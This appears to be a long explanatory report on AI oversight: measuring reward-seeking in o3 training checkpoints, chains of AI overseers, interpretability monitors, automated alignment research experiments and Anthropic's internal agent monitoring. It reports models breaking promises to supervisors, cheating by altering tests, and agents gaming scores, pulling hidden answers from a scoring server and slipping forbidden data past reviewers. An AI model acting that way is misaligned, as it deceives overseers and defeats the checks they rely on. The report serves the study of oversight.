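The grader that scores a model's outputs in training may be a program that runs tests or an AI overseer. Either way, training rewards the outputs the grader scores highly, which are not always the ones the user wants. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it forms a belief about what its grader rewards and acts on that belief. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, a critic won nearly every argument by writing at great length, which shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit a judge's weakness in training. The critic could have learned this without any idea of the judge, so it was not necessarily reward-seeking.

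Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that cares about the grader behaves exactly like one that cares about the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The method works as follows:

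1. The researchers describe a world in which the grader and another party want opposite things. For example, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second description swaps the two preferences.
2. A language model turns each description into thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models behave, so that a model can't simply copy the behaviour.
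3. The researchers train one copy of the model on the first set of documents and another copy on the second set.
4. Both copies get the same task. If each copy does what it believes the grader wants, the model is reward-seeking.

The second party is essential because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might conclude that users wanted the same thing and act on that. The researchers also avoided putting the claims in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

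In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

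A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions of the model sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend was weak or unclear on some tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

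To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

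This is good evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in the models people use. The evidence that it grows over training comes from one run of one model, the tasks were mostly short, and the tested versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

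The results partly support improving the grader, since the late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If the grader always rewarded what people want, reward-seeking would do little harm while the grader was present. But the model's honesty would still depend on its belief about the grader, so it might not last in the situations where users need it most, when nobody is grading or the grader can be fooled.

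More training examples may not fix reward-seeking. To penalise it, a developer needs cases where the grader's scores differ from the user's preferences, and something other than the original grader has to score them, because these are the cases it gets wrong. A developer can collect some of these cases from people, or keep a separate set of evaluations out of training so that the model can't learn what they reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measurement during training as an early warning, but they haven't yet shown that this works.

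### Who checks the last overseer

Suppose the online shop adds a second model to audit its classifier. The second model may miss things too, so the shop adds a third. However many it adds, nothing has checked the last one. The argument that each trustworthy overseer can check the next has the same gap, because no earlier overseer has checked the first. The chain must end in a person, an exact test, or an unexamined assumption. If models cooperated against their overseers, adding more AI systems to the chain could provide little or no protection.

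A similar problem affects human institutions. Accountants audit firms and regulators inspect accountants, but the chain of inspectors has to end somewhere. This works reasonably well, partly because mistakes have consequences outside the chain. If every reviewer at the shop misses a bug that charges people twice, customers will complain. The problem is more serious for work whose failures appear late or not at all, such as a research report with a plausible but wrong conclusion.

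**Human audits of samples.** A person can check a random sample of the overseer's decisions, which works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. If an AI judge gives the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, 200 careful audits will estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points. The shop's classifier, however, wrongly allows only about one bad request every nine weeks. An engineer who audited a random tenth of the approved requests, at a minute each, would spend nearly two hours a week and find one of those mistakes about every 90 weeks. Planted errors would reveal the classifier's miss rate much sooner, with the same limits as when the shop uses them to test the engineer.

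The sample also has to include cases on which all the overseers agree, because an auditor who checks only disagreements will never see a mistake that every overseer makes. Disagreements are more likely to contain an error, so the shop could reasonably spend most of the auditor's time on them, as long as it reserves some for requests that every model approved.

**Exact tests.** When a test compares a result with a known answer, the outcome doesn't depend on which model wrote the result or how persuasively it is argued. Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best case, because the chain of checks ended in a short statement that experts had vetted and in several independent proof checkers. But few tests cover everything that matters, and a model can learn to exploit a test in training, just as it can a judge. Redwood Research's two models learned to cheat because their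 training scored only whether code passed its tests, and the models could alter those tests. An exact test therefore has to be protected from the system it evaluates, and a person still has to decide whether passing it is what the user wanted.

**Assumptions.** Every practical chain includes some assumptions, for instance that a judge that did well on last month's cases will do well on this month's. They are less dangerous when a firm writes them down and decides what evidence would disprove them. For example, the shop could repeat its audit whenever the developer updates the classifier, because the old miss rate may no longer apply.

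### Reading a model's internal activity

The overseers described so far judge what a model does or writes. Other monitors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works. This could help detect reward-seeking in particular, since two models can behave identically for different reasons.

A model's written reasoning used to offer some of the same information, but it may be becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is now concentrating on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason is that models may now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6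 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Internal monitors have already detected things that did not appear in the text. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which such a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than the monitor's readings alone, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

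Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Its interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence, and using them as a supplement seems right for now. Even an unreliable monitor can add a lot if it tends to miss different problems from the other reviewers, which is more likely if it works from different evidence than if it is another model reading the same transcript. But if developers also used the monitor's verdicts as a reward in training, they could teach the model to satisfy the monitor.

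A monitor that reads a model's internal activity needs checking too. If it translates that activity as "the user will not notice this", there is no original text to compare the translation with. One solution is to give a model a known aim and see whether the monitor finds it. People can then check the monitor's answer because they planted the aim themselves. Højmark and colleagues tested their method in a similar way, on models trained to please a particular party, but they warn that such training probably instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A monitor that finds a planted aim could therefore still miss one that developed over a long training run.

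## Handing alignment research to AI

Developers have begun to give AI agents some of the research on building better monitors and testing whether they work. Leike suggested this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but only need to build an AI system good enough at alignment research to help them. The practical reason for doing this is that safety research done by hand will fall behind if AI accelerates the work of making models more capable.

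### How each generation would help to align the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a typical version of the plan before criticising it. They treat AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last:

1. People build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that it isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
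2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1.
3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the research in each round.

The plan has the same structure as recursive oversight, but each agent has to do research and weigh evidence as well as judge outputs. It also relies on small steps between generations, so that Agent 0 can solve the problems of aligning Agent 1.

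*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research (running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. Empirical research should be the easiest to automate, because it needs much the same skills as capabilities research. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, where agents have no clear signal of progress. Both main experiments so far gave agents a number to improve, so they tested the easier parts of the plan.

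### Weak-to-strong supervision

Nobody can yet study how people would supervise AI systems that surpass them in every relevant way. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. In weak-to-strong supervision, the weaker model is the teacher and the stronger one is the student. Researchers compare three results:

- **Weak:** how well the teacher does after training on correct answers.
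- **Student:** how well the stronger model does after training on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
- **Ceiling:** how well the stronger model does after training on correct answers.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

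A student model can outperform its teacher because it may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, so it only needs the teacher's labels to identify which task to do. The risk is that it learns to copy the teacher's mistakes instead.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. The results were much worse when the stronger model had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a skill that training on human feedback depends on.

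Later work supports the plan's reliance on small steps. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the weak model and the training objective are the main limits, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

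The comparison with human supervision is imperfect. Researchers need correct answers to calculate the ceiling, and they won't have them for tasks beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues also point out that strong models were trained on a great deal of human-level work, which makes that level of performance easier to bring out than superhuman performance would be. A future model might also imitate human errors more readily than GPT-4 imitates those of a small model.

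### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, try to improve weak-to-strong supervision. The teacher and student were small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with a vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight. The agents shared findings and code, and a separate server kept the correct answers and returned a PGR for each set of predictions.

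Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 is the best result of a long search in which the agents could submit predictions without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test data part of the search, so the figure is probably too high. Results on other tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code.

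The improvement did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues took one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, and adapted it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. They tried only one method with a simple way of scoring answers, and they suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew. Even so, the agents' methods seem to have depended partly on features of the models and data they were developed on.

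The agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, and some obtained hidden answers from the scoring server. Running the code would be sensible in ordinary work, but here it defeated the purpose of finding out how much a student can learn from a weak teacher.

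The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but none had predicted the tricks. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a follow-up covering ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. A copy proposed a method, another model checked the code against the rules, and the copy then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result.

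The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%. A method that brings no improvement on at least one benchmark scores zero overall.

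The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost all audits with Petri, an open-source tool that uses models to invent situations that might provoke bad behaviour and to grade the responses, the selected methods did better than no training.

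Anthropic writes in its summary that these methods did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the paper's appendix shows that instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together probably are not. A method usually passed the capability check unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

The study also included 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

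The contest was unequal because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A second attempt might have fixed some of those problems.

The results for deception show why best scores should not be compared with average scores. The agents' best method closed 82% of the gap in the main run, and their final result averaged 85% over several runs. The six human proposals averaged 20%. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows the 85% next to the 20%, which compares the best results of several long searches with the average of all the human proposals. Comparing the best method from each side, Anthropic reports that the agents' was 20% better.

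Even that comparison favours the agents, because their method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. If chance variation in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it really was.

The agents' main advantage may be the number of ideas they can try for the same money. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, so one idea could cost up to $1,200. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost up to $960 for a 48-hour run, not counting the chips. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did only about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

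Monitors built from Claude models found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents tried to get forbidden data or plans past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true number may be higher, since monitors from the same family as the agents may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

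The last part of the study, in which a weaker model tried to align a stronger one, is the closest existing test of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

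This is an impressive result for so little data, but the 65% needs more caution than the results on small models. Sonnet 5 optimised for the audit itself, and 65% is its best score on it. The agents working on small models never optimised for the Petri audits, so those audits were a real test. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The 65% covers ten failures, and production training has to deal with many more. Sonnet 5 also did not have to judge whether the stronger model was safe to deploy, which is the last part of the plan.

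### The argument that automated alignment could mislead its users

Most worries about handing alignment research to AI concern systems that sabotage it. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail catastrophically even if every agent is trying to help. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, many 19th-century physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether" despite a lack of evidence.

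The argument has five premises:

1. **The goal is a trustworthy assessment.** Alignment research has to produce an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out that way.
2. **The assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks.** Developers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason.
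3. **Errors in these tasks go undetected.** If human judgement is systematically wrong, human reviewers won't notice the errors, and agents trained on human feedback will learn to make them.
4. **Automation makes the errors harder to spot.** Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons, which concern how agents learn, what mistakes they make and how much research they produce.
5. **Trial and error can't correct them safely.** In physics, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. In alignment, the first sign of a mistaken assessment could be the harm done by the system it approved.

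If these premises hold, a developer could honestly conclude that a dangerous system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues infer that agents must perform the hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time, and that human approval is not a good enough signal to train them to do so.

Several studies may each be sound given their assumptions, yet combining them can lead to far too much confidence in the overall conclusion if they share an assumption that could be wrong. Suppose ten studies look for scheming in a new model, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million (0.3¹⁰). Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every study fails if it is. The chance that all ten miss the scheming is then about 5%, more than 8,000 times as high.

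### Testing the premises

Neither experiment tested the first premise, which describes the plan's purpose. The agents had to improve a score, and people decided what the score meant. Chen and colleagues argue that this made their research safer to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determined whether a method worked. That argument works well for choosing between training methods, but it doesn't settle whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

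The two experiments support the claim that choosing a measure is hard. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for resistance to planted instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised for, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Using several benchmarks improved generalisation, but someone had to realise that one was not enough.

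In another run, on a model with 32 billion parameters, the agents' highest-scoring method got a safety score of 48, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. A check that the researchers had added in advance rejected it, and the best acceptable method scored 22.

Past some point, a higher score may also stop indicating better behaviour. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. Methods near the middle achieved most of the improvement, and the top-ranked methods did little or no better. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. With so few methods, this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the concern that agents can keep improving a score after the behaviour itself has stopped improving.

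Neither experiment tested the part of the argument about combining evidence, because neither produced an overall safety assessment. However, the August study shows how shared errors could arise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the main audits for all ten failures. If it tends to overlook some subtle kind of bad behaviour, several of those results could be too favourable at once.

The experiments are limited evidence against the premise that some errors will go undetected, because the researchers had correct answers to compare the results with, which hard-to-supervise tasks lack. The researchers caught a lot of score-gaming and could understand the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the solutions than they would have needed to invent them. But without correct answers, an experiment can't count the errors that everyone missed.

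Tests of more open-ended work give some idea of how models perform when no single score measures success. In the Epoch AI tests by Hong and colleagues, which include planning research projects, the top two models scored an average of 65% when graded against the standards for staff. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, misread its own failed runs, which shows that capable models can make plausible research errors without any intent to deceive. The graders found that error, so it does not show that experts would miss most errors of this kind.

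Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. If so, the premise applies mainly to conceptual work and the final assessment. The plan would still have a serious problem, because every deployment depends on that assessment.

**Why automation might make errors harder to spot.** The evidence for the five reasons is uneven:

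- *Optimisation pressure.* Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. The agents' unexpected ways of gaming the score show how strongly they can exploit a measure, though they were pursuing a numerical score rather than a reviewer's approval.
- *Alien mistakes.* Agents may make errors that a person wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a test file a name revealing to the tested model that it is a test for scheming. In April, agents exploited patterns in the data that the researchers had not thought to remove, but this falls short of showing that such errors usually escape review.
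- *More correlated research.* Copies of one model may share the same errors. The experiments provide good evidence that they share ideas. In August, 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. When five agents started from five different human ideas, their greater variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Similar ideas don't necessarily contain the same errors, but they make shared errors more likely.
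- *Research volume.* People can't trace all the connections in a very large body of evidence. The agents in August proposed 1,601 methods, more than a person could check by rerunning them. Each came with a short paper that the agent wrote before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A second model checked the paper against the code. This helps reviewers, but it adds another AI judgement that they have to trust.
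- *Arguments people can't follow.* A solution for much more capable systems may rely on concepts that people don't understand. Neither experiment produced one, though Wen and colleagues expect such ideas eventually if developers reward only results. They suggest also training agents to be understandable.

The two experiments best support the claims about volume and similarity. They do not directly support the comparison that the fourth premise depends on, because neither measured how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in comparable human research. Human researchers also share assumptions and follow fashions.

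The agents learned from fast, harmless feedback, since a failed method wasted about half an hour of training on a small model. Chen and colleagues accept that this won't always be possible. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and others may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to cover. In those cases, alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities, where results are easier to measure.

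The fifth premise is convincing for a system that could do irreversible harm, but less so for current models, whose failures developers can often find and correct after release. The argument therefore becomes stronger as models become more capable, which is also when people would delegate most of the research. Bowkis and colleagues describe how the plan could fail but don't estimate how likely that is, and the two experiments can't provide that estimate either.

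### Three replies

**Learning from easier tasks.** Developers could train agents on tasks people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't grade. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and developers might then trust it to design a better test. Anthropic hopes improved weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to judge "fuzzier" work in a similar way.

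It is hard to check whether the skill has carried over. If the existing honesty tests are misleading, an agent that predicts their results perfectly has only learned to predict misleading results. Progress on PGR is also only limited reassurance, because the best method's score was half as high on code as on chat, and another method had no measurable effect on a production model.

Researchers can still test the general idea on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, with the novices standing in for future human supervisors. They also suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so the model can't have read the results. Both kinds of test could show how many errors survive review, which is the main figure missing from the debate, though they would miss mistakes that experts make too.

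Debate and recursive reward modelling are oversight methods that split a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using them for overall safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, remain hard to judge. The methods also have no satisfactory way to combine answers that may be wrong for the same reason. The first problem does not rule the methods out, because splitting up a question still helps if each part is easier than the whole. The second is more serious, since it could make the final estimate too confident even when every part is reasonable.

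One proposal would reduce the amount of evidence that people have to combine. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and its score would depend on how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. Reviewers could then read the new studies carefully. However, if the original conclusions were wrong, a perfect score would only show that the new studies repeated the error.

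If agents can propose and test methods cheaply, people can spend their time deciding what the agents should measure. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is already shifting toward choosing what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. This arrangement fits the evidence best, because human decisions about benchmarks, refusals and side effects determined whether the agents' results were useful, while human ideas didn't improve their searches.

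Leaving decisions about measurement to people doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, who consider measurement one of the tasks on which human judgement is flawed. Cotton-Barratt adds that developers may sometimes be better at training an aligned system than at measuring how aligned it is, in which case optimising the best available measure could make the system worse. Still, people would have more time for each of these decisions if they no longer ran the experiments, and they could keep some tests away from the agents, as Chen and colleagues did.

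Evaluation designers also need to know which failures to look for. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the failures of one generation of AI from what was known about the generation before. Researchers could check its predictions against the known failures of existing models. Checking whether the predictions are complete would be much harder for a new system that can do things none of its predecessors could.

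## How much human involvement remains in AI development

In both alignment experiments, people chose what to measure and agents did most of the remaining work. Everyday AI development seems to be moving towards a similar division of work. People still set research priorities and decide which models to release, but at Anthropic an AI system writes most of the code, and engineers could not read everything their agents produce. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which count different things, such as tasks, hours, lines of code and blocked actions.

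### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people and software oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It appeared in September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

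For the first measurement, Anthropic rates tasks on a six-level scale, from AL0 to AL5. AI plays no part at AL0, and the next levels range from assistance to collaboration. At AL4 the AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 no person is involved. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which used it to rate more than sixty research tasks and described its list of tasks as a best first attempt.

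By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the AI R&D work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

Claude also did most of the rating. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Models can misjudge their own work, so the 26% could be some way from the true figure. Written records may also miss what people contribute in conversation, which would make the AI's share look too large. The rise since February is more convincing than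 the 26% itself, because a constant bias would affect both months.

The scale describes who does the work, not how closely anyone supervises it. The engineer at the online shop who approved actions based on the agent's own summaries would count as supervising at AL4, and so would one who read every changed line. A share of tasks also doesn't show how much each task matters. One decision about research direction can determine hundreds of smaller tasks.

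### Monitoring before and after agents act

Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once, far too many for people to watch individually. One automated system checks the agents' actions before they happen and can block or change them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this system blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 over the month.

A second system examines work that agents have already finished. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. People can read that many carefully, but a harmful transcript won't reach them this way if the software ranks it too low.

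The low block rate could mean that agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses a lot, so it is not evidence that the monitoring works well. If all 21,000 blocks were correct and the monitor missed 11% of harmful actions, as auto mode did with clearly dangerous commands, about 2,600 harmful actions went ahead in August. If it missed 70%, as in the test with ambiguous requests, about 50,000 did. Testing the monitor with planted errors would help narrow this range.

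### Agent hours and human attention

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's own workforce. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study drew on personnel records, data on agent use, calendars, Slack threads, interview scorecards and conversations with 17 employees.

By August, interactive agents, which employees direct, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The six-to-one figure excludes fully autonomous agents, as 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out, so the overall ratio is higher. These ratios measure time rather than useful output, so an hour that an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent fixing a serious fault.

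The agents could do more if people answered them faster. Dominguez reports that an agent spends about 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) instead describes the 80% as a share of session delays, which would make waiting a smaller part of the whole session. Waiting time is a poor measure of oversight because it includes time when the person is away as well as time when they are studying the agent's work.

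Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) gives the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours to read a week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
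| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading a week of agent output would take non-technical employees half a work week on average. In engineering and research, it would take more than ten work weeks, which is longer than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of an agent's output is intermediate work that tests or later steps make irrelevant. But checking takes longer than reading, so an engineer who wanted to verify even a tenth of the output would have no time for anything else.

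Employees have responded by spending more time on what the study calls meta-work, which includes managing agents and building tools to track them. Its share of work rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein reports that it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. If an employee spends 22% of each hour on meta-work while agents complete six agent-hours, that comes to a little over two minutes of human management per agent-hour. Not all of that time is oversight, since it includes writing specifications for groups of agents and setting up agents that sort other agents' requests or review their output.

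Sorting requests matters because agents are bad at indicating which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as anxiously as with a bleeding finger. A person who gets dozens of equally insistent requests has to work out which ones deserve attention before reviewing them.

Code quality doesn't seem to have fallen so far. The Korean summary reports that engineers were committing 5.1 times as many changes each as in December 2025, and that colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is fairly reassuring, although people only reverse a change after someone notices a problem.

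The people who remain are more senior. Junior staff made up 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, while the company grew quickly. Hochstein notes that hiring managers now look for judgement and the ability to work independently, and worries that an industry without junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Bainbridge reported much the same concern about industrial plants.

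Outside researchers have questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The *Guardian* also reported that Anthropic could soon list on the stock market. A company that may soon list benefits from showing that its product does a lot of work, but much less from showing that employees can't keep up with that work. This incentive therefore probably affects the figures on human attention less than those on output.

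### How supervision changes with experience

A study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

As users gain experience, they therefore seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This can be a sensible use of limited attention, and it fits the finding that users reject whole plans much more often than single commands. However, the study can't show how many problems the experienced users failed to notice. They may also have interrupted more because they took on harder tasks or changed their minds about what they wanted.

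### Code, code review and choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because the measure counts lines of code, not their value.

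An automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have been a useful second check. The test covered only bugs that caused incidents, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer catches bugs in general.

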